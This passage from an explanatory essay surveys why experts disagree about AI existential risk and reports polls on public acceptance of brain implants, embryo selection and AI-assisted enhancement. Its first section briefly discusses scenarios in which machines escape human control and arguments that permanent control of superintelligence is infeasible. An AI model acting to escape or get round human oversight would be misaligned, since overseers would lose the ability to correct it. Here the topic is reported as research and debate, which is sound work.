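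Large differences in estimated risk can come from smaller disagreements about each step, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose a disaster requires three things: machines far surpass people, they escape control, and people can't recover. An optimist who puts these at 20%, 10% and 10% gets a total risk of 0.2%. A pessimist who puts them at 80%, 50% and 50% gets 20%, a hundred times as much.

Koçak and colleagues analysed disagreements over existential risk in podcast interviews. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values. Pessimists mostly argued that a misaligned superintelligence would leave no place for people, or that technology would advance faster than oversight. Optimists mostly saw no credible path to superintelligence soon, or thought that AI would lack dangerous drives because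 it is designed rather than evolved.

LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because control would require hugely complex software to run for a century without a bug.

The expert panel's estimate of catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher if AI progress was rapid, but beliefs about speed don't explain all of the disagreement. In the METR pilot, the median expert gave each of four extreme events, such as a sudden doubling of world energy use, a chance of over 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups were told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, because the superforecasters still expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst. The more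 basic disagreement is probably about what happens after AI speeds up, particularly whether people could still intervene.

Some of the disagreement may also come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the field's basic ideas. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. That could mean the arguments are persuasive, or just that worried people read more of them.

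### Would people accept enhancement?

About 78% of American adults wouldn't want a brain implant that let them process information far more quickly and accurately, according to *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022). The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 adults for the report in November 2021, using a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Only 13% thought widespread use of the implants would be good for society, 56% thought it would be bad, and the rest weren't sure.

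Embryo selection was more popular than gene editing. In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked more than 6,800 Americans whether they would use a free, safe service that raised their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. About 38% said they would probably use it if the service was embryo selection, compared with 28% for gene editing and 68% for a test-preparation course.

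Both polls predate Neuralink's first human patient, and neither covered merging with AI. Respondents also chose without any pressure from rivals. Someone who rejects an implant today might change her mind if half her colleagues had one. If people like her still refused, Musk's hope that billions of people would share control of AI through implants would fail, and the willing minority could become the elite that Vinge feared.

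People seem more comfortable with enhancement through ordinary use of AI, though the public is less sure than the experts. In the spring 2026 panel, 73% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems over the next 20 years, compared with 49% of the public. For difficult decisions, 58% of experts expected people to get better at making them, while the public was almost evenly split between better and worse. Trials of people who work with AI have so far given some support to both sides.

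Elon University's 2026 essay collection, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, has more than 200 replies to a question about how people might embrace, resist or struggle with AI. The futurist Roger Spitz worries less about superintelligence than about "superstupidity", in which people trust AI so much that they stop thinking for themselves. Spitz (2026) argues that AI could cause this without human-level intelligence, because it would only have to handle complex systems better than people do. Essays like this can suggest dangers that survey designers overlooked, but they can't show how many people share the worry.

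None of these surveys covers what would happen if enhanced people and self-improving machines coexisted. Pew covered AI and enhancement in the same survey, but in separate questions. The expert panel's method would suit the combined question, because forecasters who already estimate the risk under slow and rapid AI progress could also estimate it with and without a generation of enhanced overseers. The difference would show how much they expect enhancement to reduce the risk, if at all.
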